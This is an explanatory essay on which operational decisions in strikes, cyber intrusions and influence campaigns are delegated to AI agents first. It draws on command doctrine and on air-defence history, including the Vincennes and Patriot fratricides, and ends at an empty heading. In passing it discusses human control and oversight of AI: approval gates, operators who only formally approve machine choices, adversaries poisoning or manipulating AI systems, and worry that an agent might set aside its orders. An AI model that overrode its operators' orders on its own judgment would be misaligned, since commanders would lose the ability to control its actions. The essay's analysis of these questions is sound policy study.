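# Which decisions are handed to AI agents first in military, cyber and influence operations

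## The decisions in an operation and what it means to delegate them

Armed forces, intelligence services and criminal groups use artificial intelligence in operations against opponents, such as air strikes, break-ins to computer networks and campaigns to sway public opinion. Each operation involves many decisions. In an air strike, for example, someone decides why to act, someone picks the target, and a person or machine determines exactly when to release the bomb. People can keep some of these decisions and hand others to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. Which decisions people hand over first affects who controls an operation and who is accountable for it.

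### One air strike, taken apart

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article by Merel Ekelhof on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 mission to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Ekelhof is a researcher who interviewed practitioners about how they choose and attack targets. By the time the pilot takes off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander at headquarters have vetted and approved the target. They have also recommended which bombs to use, fixed the point where the bombs should land, and estimated that harm to civilians is likely to be low if the crew takes certain precautions.

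The pilot gets all this in a package, and their main job is to fly to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. Nobody in the cockpit is likely to see the compound through the weather. A computer indicates the best moment to release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite signals. Where the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, a commander can let the pilot strike without calling in for approval first. Afterwards someone has to work out what the bomb did, and at first they can often confirm only that it hit.

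This strike is tactical in size, as most people would say, but it involves several different kinds of decision. The moment of release is a calculation. Permission to attack without asking again is a grant of discretion. Judging whether the bomb had its intended effect requires information that the cockpit does not have. Calling all three tactical does not help decide which of them to hand to a machine. "Strategic" is just as coarse, since it covers both the aim of a war and the things a force must not do in pursuit of it.

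### The eight decisions

Eight decisions describe the strike better.

| Decision | What it settles | In the F-16 strike | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why to act at all, and to what end | Leaders far above the pilot set the objectives | Strategic |
| Limits | What the operation may not do, and how much harm or risk is acceptable | Law and restrictions from above bind everyone below | Strategic |
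| Target choice | Whom or what to act against | Headquarters approves the compound before take-off | Operational |
| Plan | By what means and in what sequence | Planners recommend the bombs and the aim point | Operational |
| Commitment | Whether to pass from preparation to attack, or from one step to a graver one | A commander approves the attack, or leaves the last word to the pilot | Operational |
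| Execution | The actions themselves, moment by moment | A computer gives the cue, the pilot presses the switch, the bomb steers | Tactical |
| Assessment | What the action achieved | The pilot reports, and other sources fill the gaps | Tactical |
| Ending | When to stop, and on what terms | No single sortie settles this | Strategic |

The list fits other kinds of operation with small changes of wording. In a network intrusion, the target is an organisation or a machine, the plan is how to get in, and commitment is the step from exploring the network to stealing or destroying data. In an influence campaign, the target is an audience, execution is writing and posting, and assessment is judging whether anybody changed their mind.

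Commitment is easy to confuse with execution because a pilot seems to do both with one press of a button. They are separate, since an intruder who has sat quietly in a network for months has carried out thousands of actions without yet committing to anything more serious than watching.

Armed forces record these decisions in different documents. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) traces an operation from strategy through doctrine (the accepted methods of a force) and plans to rules of engagement and orders. Roughly, the purpose is in the strategy, many of the limits are in the rules of engagement, and the commitment is in the orders.

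### Levels of war, and where they mislead

The last column of the table uses the standard three levels of war. The strategic level covers ends and limits, the operational level covers the campaigns that serve them, and the tactical level covers single battles and engagements. The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists four levels because it splits strategy into a national level and a level for each theatre, the region under one senior commander. The manual defines an operation as a series of tactical actions that share a purpose or theme.

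The U.S. Army added the middle level to its doctrine in 1982 to connect what units do in the field with military strategy. LeFever (2020) argues in *Levels of Failure* that the scheme later grew to cover national policy, and that it does so badly. Even the Army's manual treats the levels as concepts without firm boundaries, and notes that some commanders work at more than one.

Choosing targets involves decisions at more than one level. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes NATO's procedure for planned targets as a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides which sets of targets the staff may consider. Analysts look for candidates and judge how much each one contributes to the enemy's operations. Reviewers check the intelligence and the law, and the staff rank the candidates that remain. Finally, whoever carries out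 the attack must confirm that what they see is the target on the list. Most of the choosing happens between the first filter, which is strategic, and the last, which is tactical.

Vestner reports an argument that tactical uses of AI mostly involve rule-based decisions, while higher-level decisions often depend on values. This holds for the release of a bomb, but less well for the approval of a single target, where staff have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without a rule that determines the answer.

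The level of a decision depends on its consequences as well as on the rank of the person who makes it, so rank and the size of the action can also mislead. Suppose one aircraft drops one bomb on a building with a head of state inside. The pilot's part is the same as over the compound, but the strike could start a war, widen one, or remove the only person able to end it. Choosing that target and committing to hit it are therefore strategic decisions, whoever makes them. Sari notes that under NATO's procedure, staff flag sensitive targets at the outset, and planning waits for additional approval at the strategic or national level. A junior operator whose single command would black out a country's power grid is in the same position as the pilot.

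### Agents, older automation and opponents

An agent chooses and takes actions itself, over many steps, in pursuit of a goal. Many older machines act without a person but are not agents in this sense. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the U.S. Navy in 1980, searches for airborne threats, evaluates them, fires and checks for a kill, with no operator input during the engagement. But it follows a fixed routine against a narrow class of targets. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is similarly limited.

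According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy still arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. "Autonomous weapon" therefore means something different from "agent". An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets on its own after activation, while "agent" describes how widely a system chooses among possible actions, whether or not it carries a weapon. The article also discusses "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that go beyond sorting information and plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

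It also helps to consider a system's functions separately. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, object to calling a system autonomous when only some of its functions are. They would give software more latitude in gathering and classifying intelligence, but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. This is a recommendation, not a finding about what armed forces do, but the eight decisions follow the same approach of looking at each function separately.

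An operation is adversarial when the opponent adapts, deceives and punishes delay. All three put pressure on whoever, or whatever, makes the decisions:

- Opponents adapt. U.S. policy requires tests of autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.
- They deceive. Vestner cites a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems, which found that malicious manipulation of those systems could severely damage strategic stability.
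- They punish delay. NATO has a faster procedure for targets that turn up unexpectedly and call for an immediate response. The staff apply the same kinds of criteria in less time, and may know less about the target when they attack.

An opponent can shift a decision from a person to a machine. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a person chose the targets, even though nobody on the brigade's side decided to delegate that choice.

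### Delegation, formal authority and real authority

Delegation means giving someone or something else the power to make a decision, within stated limits. The F-16 pilot, for example, is allowed to strike without calling in, but only while the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low. Officers have long delegated decisions to one another. Under mission command, the superior states the intent and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it.

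Economic models of delegation distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what is decided. The distinction is useful in the F-16 example. The pilot has formal authority over the release, since no bomb falls until the pilot presses the switch. But the pilot has gathered no intelligence on the compound and done no legal analysis, and a computer has worked out the timing. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without awareness of the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense. One could answer that a well-briefed pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it.

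Ekelhof gives both sides of that dispute and suspects that it focuses on the wrong person. The ICRC article describes control over a strike as shared by many people at many points, with critical decisions made well before anyone releases a weapon. On this view, people at headquarters kept real authority over the choice of target, and the computer took over only part of the execution. That seems right for this mission, but it would not be right for one in which headquarters approved whatever list of targets a program produced.

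Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend options and leave the formal choice to a person. The software in the Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Sari finds that such tools are used at every stage of targeting, though none runs the whole process. People sometimes still have an open decision to make, but in other cases the software may leave them little to do except confirm its output.

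Plans raise the same difficulty. Vestner describes a U.S. Army program that turns a rough sketch of goals and actions into a detailed course of action, then tests whether it is feasible. A commander who approves the plan has formal authority over it, but how much real authority remains depends on whether the commander could have spotted its flaws or thought of an alternative. Vestner expects that powerful planning systems may blur the line between planning and deciding.

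An approval gate is a point where an operation stops until a person agrees to continue. If there had been more civilians near the compound, a commander might well have added a gate by requiring the pilot to call in and wait for an answer. The low-risk mission has no such gate but is otherwise the same. In an intrusion, a gate might stop an agent from copying any data until its operator consents. Gates secure formal authority, but they secure real authority only if the person who must approve understands the request and has time to refuse it.

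### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for human control of decisions are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023.

With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An example is a guided missile that homes in on its own after someone picks the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the person out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation without anyone needing to step in. The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly work this way even without a radio link to an operator.

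Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop depends on operating procedure as well as hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the entire mission and the operator can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still had to make the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. Just Security concludes that design and operating procedure together make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Presumably a change of procedure could also make it autonomous.

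U.S. policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and a four-star general said something close to this in 2021. The phrase never appeared in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the version then in force. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that U.S. officials have deliberately kept flexible. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

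The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so the three phrases apply to intrusions and influence campaigns only by analogy. In that use, a person in the loop approves each target or step before the agent acts, a person on the loop watches the agent and can stop it, and a person out of the loop sets a goal and reads the results. Even then, the phrases describe single decisions better than whole operations, since the same person may be in the loop for commitment and out of it for execution.

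### Four predictions about the order

Four bodies of experience suggest different answers about which decisions pass to agents first. Command doctrine suggests that agents take over lower-level decisions first, starting with execution and assessment, then targets and plans, and finally the operation's purpose, its limits and when to end it. The history of air defence and nuclear command suggests that the decisions with the shortest deadlines go first, whatever their level. Algorithmic trading suggests that people first hand over decisions whose results they can score and whose possible losses they can cap. Research on how people follow machine advice suggests that systems advise before they have authority, shaping decisions that people still have the formal right to make.

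## The view that lower-level decisions go first: command doctrine

Most Western armies teach mission command, which leaves the choice of means to subordinates. If people treat AI agents as a new kind of subordinate, they will hand over lower-level decisions first.

### From Moltke to NATO

Prussian officers developed this approach after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806. According to the US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, the reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave the tactical details to people on the spot. He also warned that a general who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and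 ends up with more than one person can do.

The German army put these ideas into its regulations in 1888, after wars with Denmark, Austria and France. Germans call the approach *Auftragstaktik*. The superior provides a goal, resources and a time frame.

American generals sometimes worked this way too. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, and let him decide how. But Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within days. Grant had delegated the planning but kept a chance to object, much as a commander does when an AI agent drafts a plan and waits for approval.

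The Army delegates decisions because subordinates usually know more about the situation in front of them, nobody at headquarters could keep up with every decision in a battle, and opportunities vanish while subordinates wait for an answer. These reasons apply to agents at least as well as to junior officers, since software can make a great many decisions very quickly. Another possible reason is that low-level mistakes, such as a squad taking the wrong road, are usually smaller and easier to correct than high-level ones, such as a government starting the wrong war.

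US commanders identify which decisions only they can make. They can delegate authority but not responsibility for the result. NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's main statement of doctrine, combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. The subordinate decides where to concentrate effort, which risks to take and how to synchronise activities. The superior specifies the method only where coordination or a political, legal or military restraint requires it.

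Officers disagree about how far down the chain of command planning should be delegated. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, criticises writers who reduce the principle to centralised planning, or centralised control, with decentralised execution. If subordinates are given only execution, mission command means very little, because even Russia's rigid system decentralises execution. The US Air Force's *AFDP 1-1, Mission Command* calls for centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. All these versions leave the purpose to senior commanders and execution to subordinates, but they differ over how much planning and control to delegate.

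How much control a commander should keep also depends on the type of operation, not just the level of the decision. The US Army recommends tight control for tactical operations in which many units must coordinate closely, such as an air assault, but loose control for a pursuit, which is also tactical.

### Whether an agent could meet the conditions

The Army's manual lists seven principles that mission command depends on: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They were written with people in mind, and AI agents fit some of them better than others.

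Competence is the requirement for delegation that agents are most likely to meet. Commanders give more authority to subordinates who have shown in training and on earlier assignments that they can do the job. An agent can repeat one exercise thousands of times, which no lieutenant can, so a commander could have much better evidence of how well it performs a narrow task. But that evidence only covers situations like the exercise, and an opponent has good reason to create different ones.

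Trust is harder to establish. In NATO doctrine it grows through shared experience and requires both sides to accept a reasonable number of mistakes. An agent can build up a record, but an updated version may behave differently from the one that earned it, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict and punish a commander who breaks the law, but not a robot. An officer who delegates to an agent therefore has no subordinate to share the blame with, and could reasonably delegate less than the agent's competence alone would justify.

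Shared understanding comes from common schooling, doctrine and experience. NATO warns commanders not to assume it when they work with other countries' forces or with civilians, and an AI agent has even less in common with a commander than those groups do. The agent can have all the doctrine and every report of the day available at once, but it is less certain whether it would notice that an order had stopped making sense.

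Under the US Army's principle of disciplined initiative, subordinates must notice when orders no longer fit the situation and act on their own. If they're unsure whether to call their commander first or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should seize it, provided they can stay within the commander's intent. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups of them attacked whatever enemy forces were nearby, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

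Few commanders would want an agent to set aside its orders because it thinks they are out of date, which is close to what people fear about losing control of AI. Armies may therefore give agents a subordinate's tasks without a subordinate's discretion. That would still be delegation from the bottom up, but it would be closer to the detailed orders that Moltke disliked than to mission command.

Clear intent depends mostly on the superior. US commanders write their intent themselves, in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember. It states the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should exist at the end. Soldiers fill the gaps from their training and common sense. An agent might fill them differently, so delegating execution to agents could make more work for commanders, who would have to spell out more, especially the limits.

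Armies also do not always follow their doctrine, even with human subordinates. While the Army was revising its manual, General Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis. He added that for some of them, practice differed significantly from the ideal.

### Prediction for machines, judgment for people

Mission command explains why superiors delegate, but it wasn't designed to explain which tasks suit machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) address that question in *Prediction and Judgment* with an argument from economics. AI lowers the price of prediction, which raises the value of the good data and human judgment that prediction needs, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter.

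*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding what is valuable, including which aims to pursue and what the force must not do. On this account, machines have taken over military work in a particular order. Industrial machinery first helped with action, by moving troops and delivering fire. Digital systems then collected and distributed data, and AI is now taking on prediction, which leaves judgment to people.

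Whether a machine can take over a whole task depends on how good the data are and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong people |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

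This supports the bottom-up view at the top of the hierarchy, since strategy stays with people, but supports it less well at the bottom. Logistics and administration, which go first, are routine work far from the fighting. Combat decisions rank below strategy, but they often rely on poor data, which the opponent is trying to make worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to poison the data or change the problem that the AI has learned to solve.

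They also say AI would concentrate decisions when people can state in advance which action should follow each prediction, because a single judgment at the top can then govern thousands of cases. Otherwise, AI would spread decisions out, since someone has to judge each case as it comes and more of that work falls to junior personnel. A corporal with powerful AI tools might need to understand local politics, check whether the data are reliable and reconfigure the software.

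Lindsay (2023) extends this argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adding that commercial AI works well partly because it operates among stable institutions, with plenty of data and repeated chances to learn. War is rare and lawless by comparison, so Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly in settings that resemble a well-run bureaucracy, and to adopt more formal procedures to make it work. The paper also distinguishes conventional war from espionage and subversion, which work through institutions that both sides share. If that is right, agents might do better in cyber and influence operations than on a battlefield, because computer networks and social media are orderly and full of data. It would still be difficult to judge whether such an operation had succeeded because, as Lindsay notes, these conflicts tend to be long and ambiguous.

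The challenge to this view concerns the highest-level decisions. Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) reports on a project about AI in decisions to go to war. The project's contributors expect AI to enter these decisions gradually. They worry that leaders will accept what a computer produces and become less likely to use, or maintain, their own judgment. On this view, people could keep the formal authority to start a war while AI shaped the decision, and the division between machine prediction and human judgment would break down in the most important decisions.

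Prediction is too narrow a concept for today's agents, which write plans and carry them out over many steps. Software can also predict judgments. Given enough records of what a commander approved and refused, an agent could estimate what that commander would decide next, and the commander might find the estimates good enough to stop checking. The judgment would still originate with a person, but that person would make fewer of the decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore holds up better for setting purpose and limits, where somebody has to say what is worth doing, than for making plans and choosing among similar targets.

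### How authority has moved among people

American rules on air strikes have moved authority both up and down the chain of command. In 2013 the Obama administration required high-level review of strikes outside active war zones. The first Trump administration gave commanders more freedom in 2017. President Biden brought approvals back to the White House in 2021 and issued a permanent policy in 2022. This history counts against the view that delegation simply runs from the bottom up, because on that view authority would move down as trust grew and then stay there.

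The rules changed again in February 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that returned authority over air strikes and special operations raids to commanders, as CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported. Some high-profile strikes had previously needed the agreement of senior White House and Pentagon officials, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. The new rules let high-ranking officers attack without White House approval if the target has already been officially designated a terrorist. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said military leaders blamed the old system for slow responses.

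These reversals followed elections, not improvements in weapons or training, and affected only some of the eight decisions. Commanders gained the power to commit to a strike and to choose among people in an approved category, but officials in Washington still defined the category. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operations member who later worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes had often stalled at "chokepoints". He thought this made sense for operations with major geopolitical implications, but not for every strike.

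Approval rules can vary by type of strike, even within one command. US Africa Command separates deliberate strikes from defensive ones, which protect American or partner forces in imminent danger, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. For deliberate strikes, military lawyers must determine whether the people targeted are lawful combatants.

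Mission command assumes that the superior sets firm limits before leaving decisions to subordinates. Hegseth has also loosened those limits. In a speech at Quantico quoted by Just Security, he promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" and an end to overbearing rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) objects that the Pentagon under Hegseth has weakened the posts and procedures meant to keep operations within the laws of war. A subordinate who gains authority as the limits loosen has more discretion than either change alone would give, and the same would be true of an AI agent.

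Authority over cyber attacks followed a similar path. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in 2012, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life or serious damage to property. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allowed the president to delegate well-defined powers to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, so fewer of them needed a long White House review. The Biden administration reviewed the arrangement in 2022 and, according to press reports, left much of the delegation in place.

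In cyber operations, the decision to take a technically small action can stay with senior people. According to NATO, national governments keep control of some capabilities at the highest level because of their impact, their secrecy, or the risk that they will stop working once an opponent has seen them. A few commands might use up an advantage that took years to build. An AI agent could be able to enter those commands long before anyone is willing to let it decide to do so.

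The history also suggests that delegation to agents could be reversed. An administration that distrusts agents could require more approvals, much as Biden's did for strikes. That works only while there are still people who know how to make the decision. If a headquarters has let an agent choose targets for five years and moved its analysts elsewhere, the people put back in charge may do little more than approve the agent's choices.

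### Better communications can pull decisions upward

The main evidence against the bottom-up view is that superiors have often taken decisions back as soon as they could communicate with the battlefield. IDGA's *The Changing Nature of the Facets of Mission Command* points out that limited communications used to keep senior leaders out of day-to-day operations. Some of the delegation that armies now present as a principle may have been forced on them by poor communications. The US Army's 1905 regulations hint at this, since they told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when orders would take a long time to arrive.

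During the Crimean War, a telegraph cable completed in 1855 let London and Paris send instructions to their generals within hours instead of weeks, which gave the two governments an early chance to interfere. A century later, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers approved bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch at the White House, making choices that a general might have expected to make.

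Live video from drones goes further, because headquarters can watch the same scene as the operator. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that digital networks let political and strategic leaders control even tactical events in real time. A commander who once resembled a coach who gives a team general guidance can become a chess player who moves each piece. The operational level might shrink or disappear if the people at the top can deal directly with those at the bottom. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that leaders will also bypass the staff who advise them.

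AI could strengthen this pull. It can sort through thousands of reports and video feeds to show a senior leader the few that matter, which removes part of Moltke's objection that one person can't do everybody's work. It can also carry out detailed orders without the resentment or loss of initiative that micromanagement causes in people. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies that a leader who can write down the rules in advance has little need for officers in between.

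Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, accept that better visibility may tempt leaders to supervise tactical decisions too closely. They propose using AI to give each level only the information it needs. Large amounts of data would flow up from the field, and short, relevant guidance would flow back down. They cite research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, so a general would do better not seeing every video feed.

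Matei and Reed illustrate this with the example of a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut. Software has processed terabytes of drone footage, but the officer needs only one alert, about a suspected armoured column three kilometres away, to request a strike. Meanwhile, analysts at headquarters study the wider pattern. This division of work keeps the decision at a lower level, and nobody has to review all the data.

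It is a good description of how command could work, but it doesn't show that senior leaders, who could open the same feed, would leave the officer alone. The officer's freedom also depends on which information the software displayed, so some real authority over the target may already have passed to the software. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* takes a more flexible view, treating central control and delegation as ends of a spectrum along which commanders should move as the mission requires.

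Centralisation would weaken mission command more than it would weaken the prediction that agents will be handed lower-level decisions first. Junior officers can lose some decisions to their superiors and others to agents at the same time. A general might take over the choice of targets and have agents carry out the attacks, with fewer people in between. Agents would still take over execution first, and people would still decide the purpose. But the plan and the choice of targets, which are predicted to pass to agents next, might move up to the general first.

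### The order this view predicts

Applied to the eight decisions, the bottom-up view gives roughly this order:

| Order | Decision | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution | Every version of the doctrine leaves it to subordinates, and single mistakes are usually small |
| 2 | Assessment | Checking whether an attack hit is routine work close to the action |
| 3 | Plan | Subordinates choose the means, though a superior may review them |
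| 4 | Target choice | Superiors can approve a category and let others choose within it |
| 5 | Commitment | Superiors delegate it for some cases and take it back when the political risk grows |
| 6 | Limits | They define what every subordinate may do |
| 7 | Ending | It depends on whether the result is worth the cost |
| 8 | Purpose | Everything below depends on it |

The order in the table is more certain at the top and bottom than in the middle. A force that centralises planning may well hand plans to agents later than targets, and commitment can be delegated early when there is no time to ask for approval. Some governments, for example, have given officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

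Agents would probably take over assessment in two stages. Software can compare images of a building before and after a strike, but NATO also expects commanders to assess changes in people's attitudes and whether an operation is bringing the desired end state closer. Those judgments require an understanding of the operation's purpose, so agents would take them over much later, along with the decision to stop.

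## The view that decisions with the shortest deadlines go first: air defence and nuclear command

On this view, people hand over a decision when they cannot make it fast enough or cannot reach the place where someone has to make it, and the decision's level matters much less. Command doctrine puts the decision to attack fairly late in the order of delegation, after execution, assessment and planning. Yet since 1980 American warships have carried guns that can open fire without anyone's approval. The Navy allowed this because crews had no time to approve each shot, not because it had slowly come to trust the guns.

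### How many seconds a crew has

Suppose a missile skims the sea at a height of five metres towards a ship whose radar stands 20 metres above the water. Because the Earth curves, the radar cannot see the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. Suppose also that the ship wants to destroy it at least five kilometres out. The time left for a decision is then

T = (R − r) / v − r / u − s

where R is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, r is the distance at which the ship's interceptor meets it, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and s is the time the radar and computer need to establish a track. If the interceptor averages one kilometre per second and the track takes five seconds, the ship loses ten seconds before anyone decides anything.

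| Incoming missile | Speed | Flight time from 28 km to 5 km | Time left to decide | Time per missile if eight arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic | 0.3 km/s | 77 seconds | 67 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Supersonic | 0.9 km/s | 26 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |

These are round numbers, not the specifications of particular weapons. An officer who needs 20 or 30 seconds to look at the track, check whether it could be friendly and give an order has time to deal with one subsonic missile, but not with a supersonic one or with eight of either kind. Phalanx, the last line of defence, has even less time because it can hit a missile only within about 1.5 kilometres. The subsonic missile crosses that distance in five seconds and the supersonic one in less than two.

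Better sensors can give the crew time to make the decision themselves. If an aircraft overhead detected the supersonic missile at 150 kilometres, the crew would have about two and a half minutes. The deadline therefore depends on the defender's whole force as well as the enemy's missile, and a navy that wants people to decide can pay for earlier warning.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Aegis is the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Both have several modes, which Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomy policy, describes in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis crews write rules that define a threat by features such as speed, altitude and heading, then choose how far the computer may act on those rules.

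| System and mode | Who detects and classifies | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's own radar and computer | The gun, unless the crew stops it |
| Aegis, Manual | Radar and computer track, and the crew judges | The crew |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto and Auto SM | The computer applies the crew's rules | The computer prepares the shot, but a person must act before launch |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The computer applies the crew's rules | The computer, unless the crew stops it |
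| Patriot, semi-automatic | The computer classifies, and the crew can check | The crew approves each launch |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer classifies, and the crew can check | The computer, unless the crew stops it |

In the most automatic modes, the machine chooses among incoming targets, commits to firing at each one and carries out the firing. The crew sets the limits by writing or accepting the rules, and it decides when to switch the mode on and off. A captain who turns on Auto-Special has committed in advance to shooting at everything that fits the rules. Giving a computer authority ahead of time, for use if stated conditions arise, is a form of pre-delegation.

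Crews do not leave these modes on all the time, and that caution can leave a ship undefended. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the crew never fired.

### When people and machines got it wrong

The crew of USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in the Gulf on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles brought down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

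*Vincennes* shows that keeping a person in charge of a hurried decision does not guarantee good judgment, even with several minutes available. The crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong although the computer had it right. But the case supports automation less than some people claim, because Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and whether it would have fired in Auto-Special depends on rules that the same crew would have written.

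Patriot's failures in the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved more trust in the machine. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic request to identify itself. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected the computer. A person approved the launch but had little information beyond the computer's classification.

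A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock destroyed a Patriot radar, without killing anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's account, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean them to fire yet. Because the battery was in automatic mode, they fired once they were ready.

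The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report that it summarised in 2005. Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, its intended targets, with nine engagements that the board judged successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that Patriot units were not well connected to the rest of the air defence network. It also criticised the Army for running the system largely automatically and teaching operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq never launched one. The board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

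So the Army had delegated for the shortest deadline it could imagine, then fought a war with longer ones. This fits the view that people delegate because time is short, but it also means they may set the machine for a deadline they fear and not change the setting when the real one is different.

### Speed or clutter

Air defence decisions must be made quickly, but targets are also fairly easy to find in the sky. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a person in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised an attack. It was the wrong place,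 and two Rangers were wounded.

A serious rival to the time view is that automation depends on whether the machine can recognise the situation it has authority to act on. Infantry often have only a second or two to decide whether to shoot, less than an Aegis crew has, but armies have been far slower to automate the rifle than navies have been to automate the ship's gun. A short deadline is evidently not enough if the machine can't recognise the situation. Patriot in 2003 fits both accounts. It was automated because its crews had little time, and the automation was dangerous because the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

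### When nobody can reach the weapon

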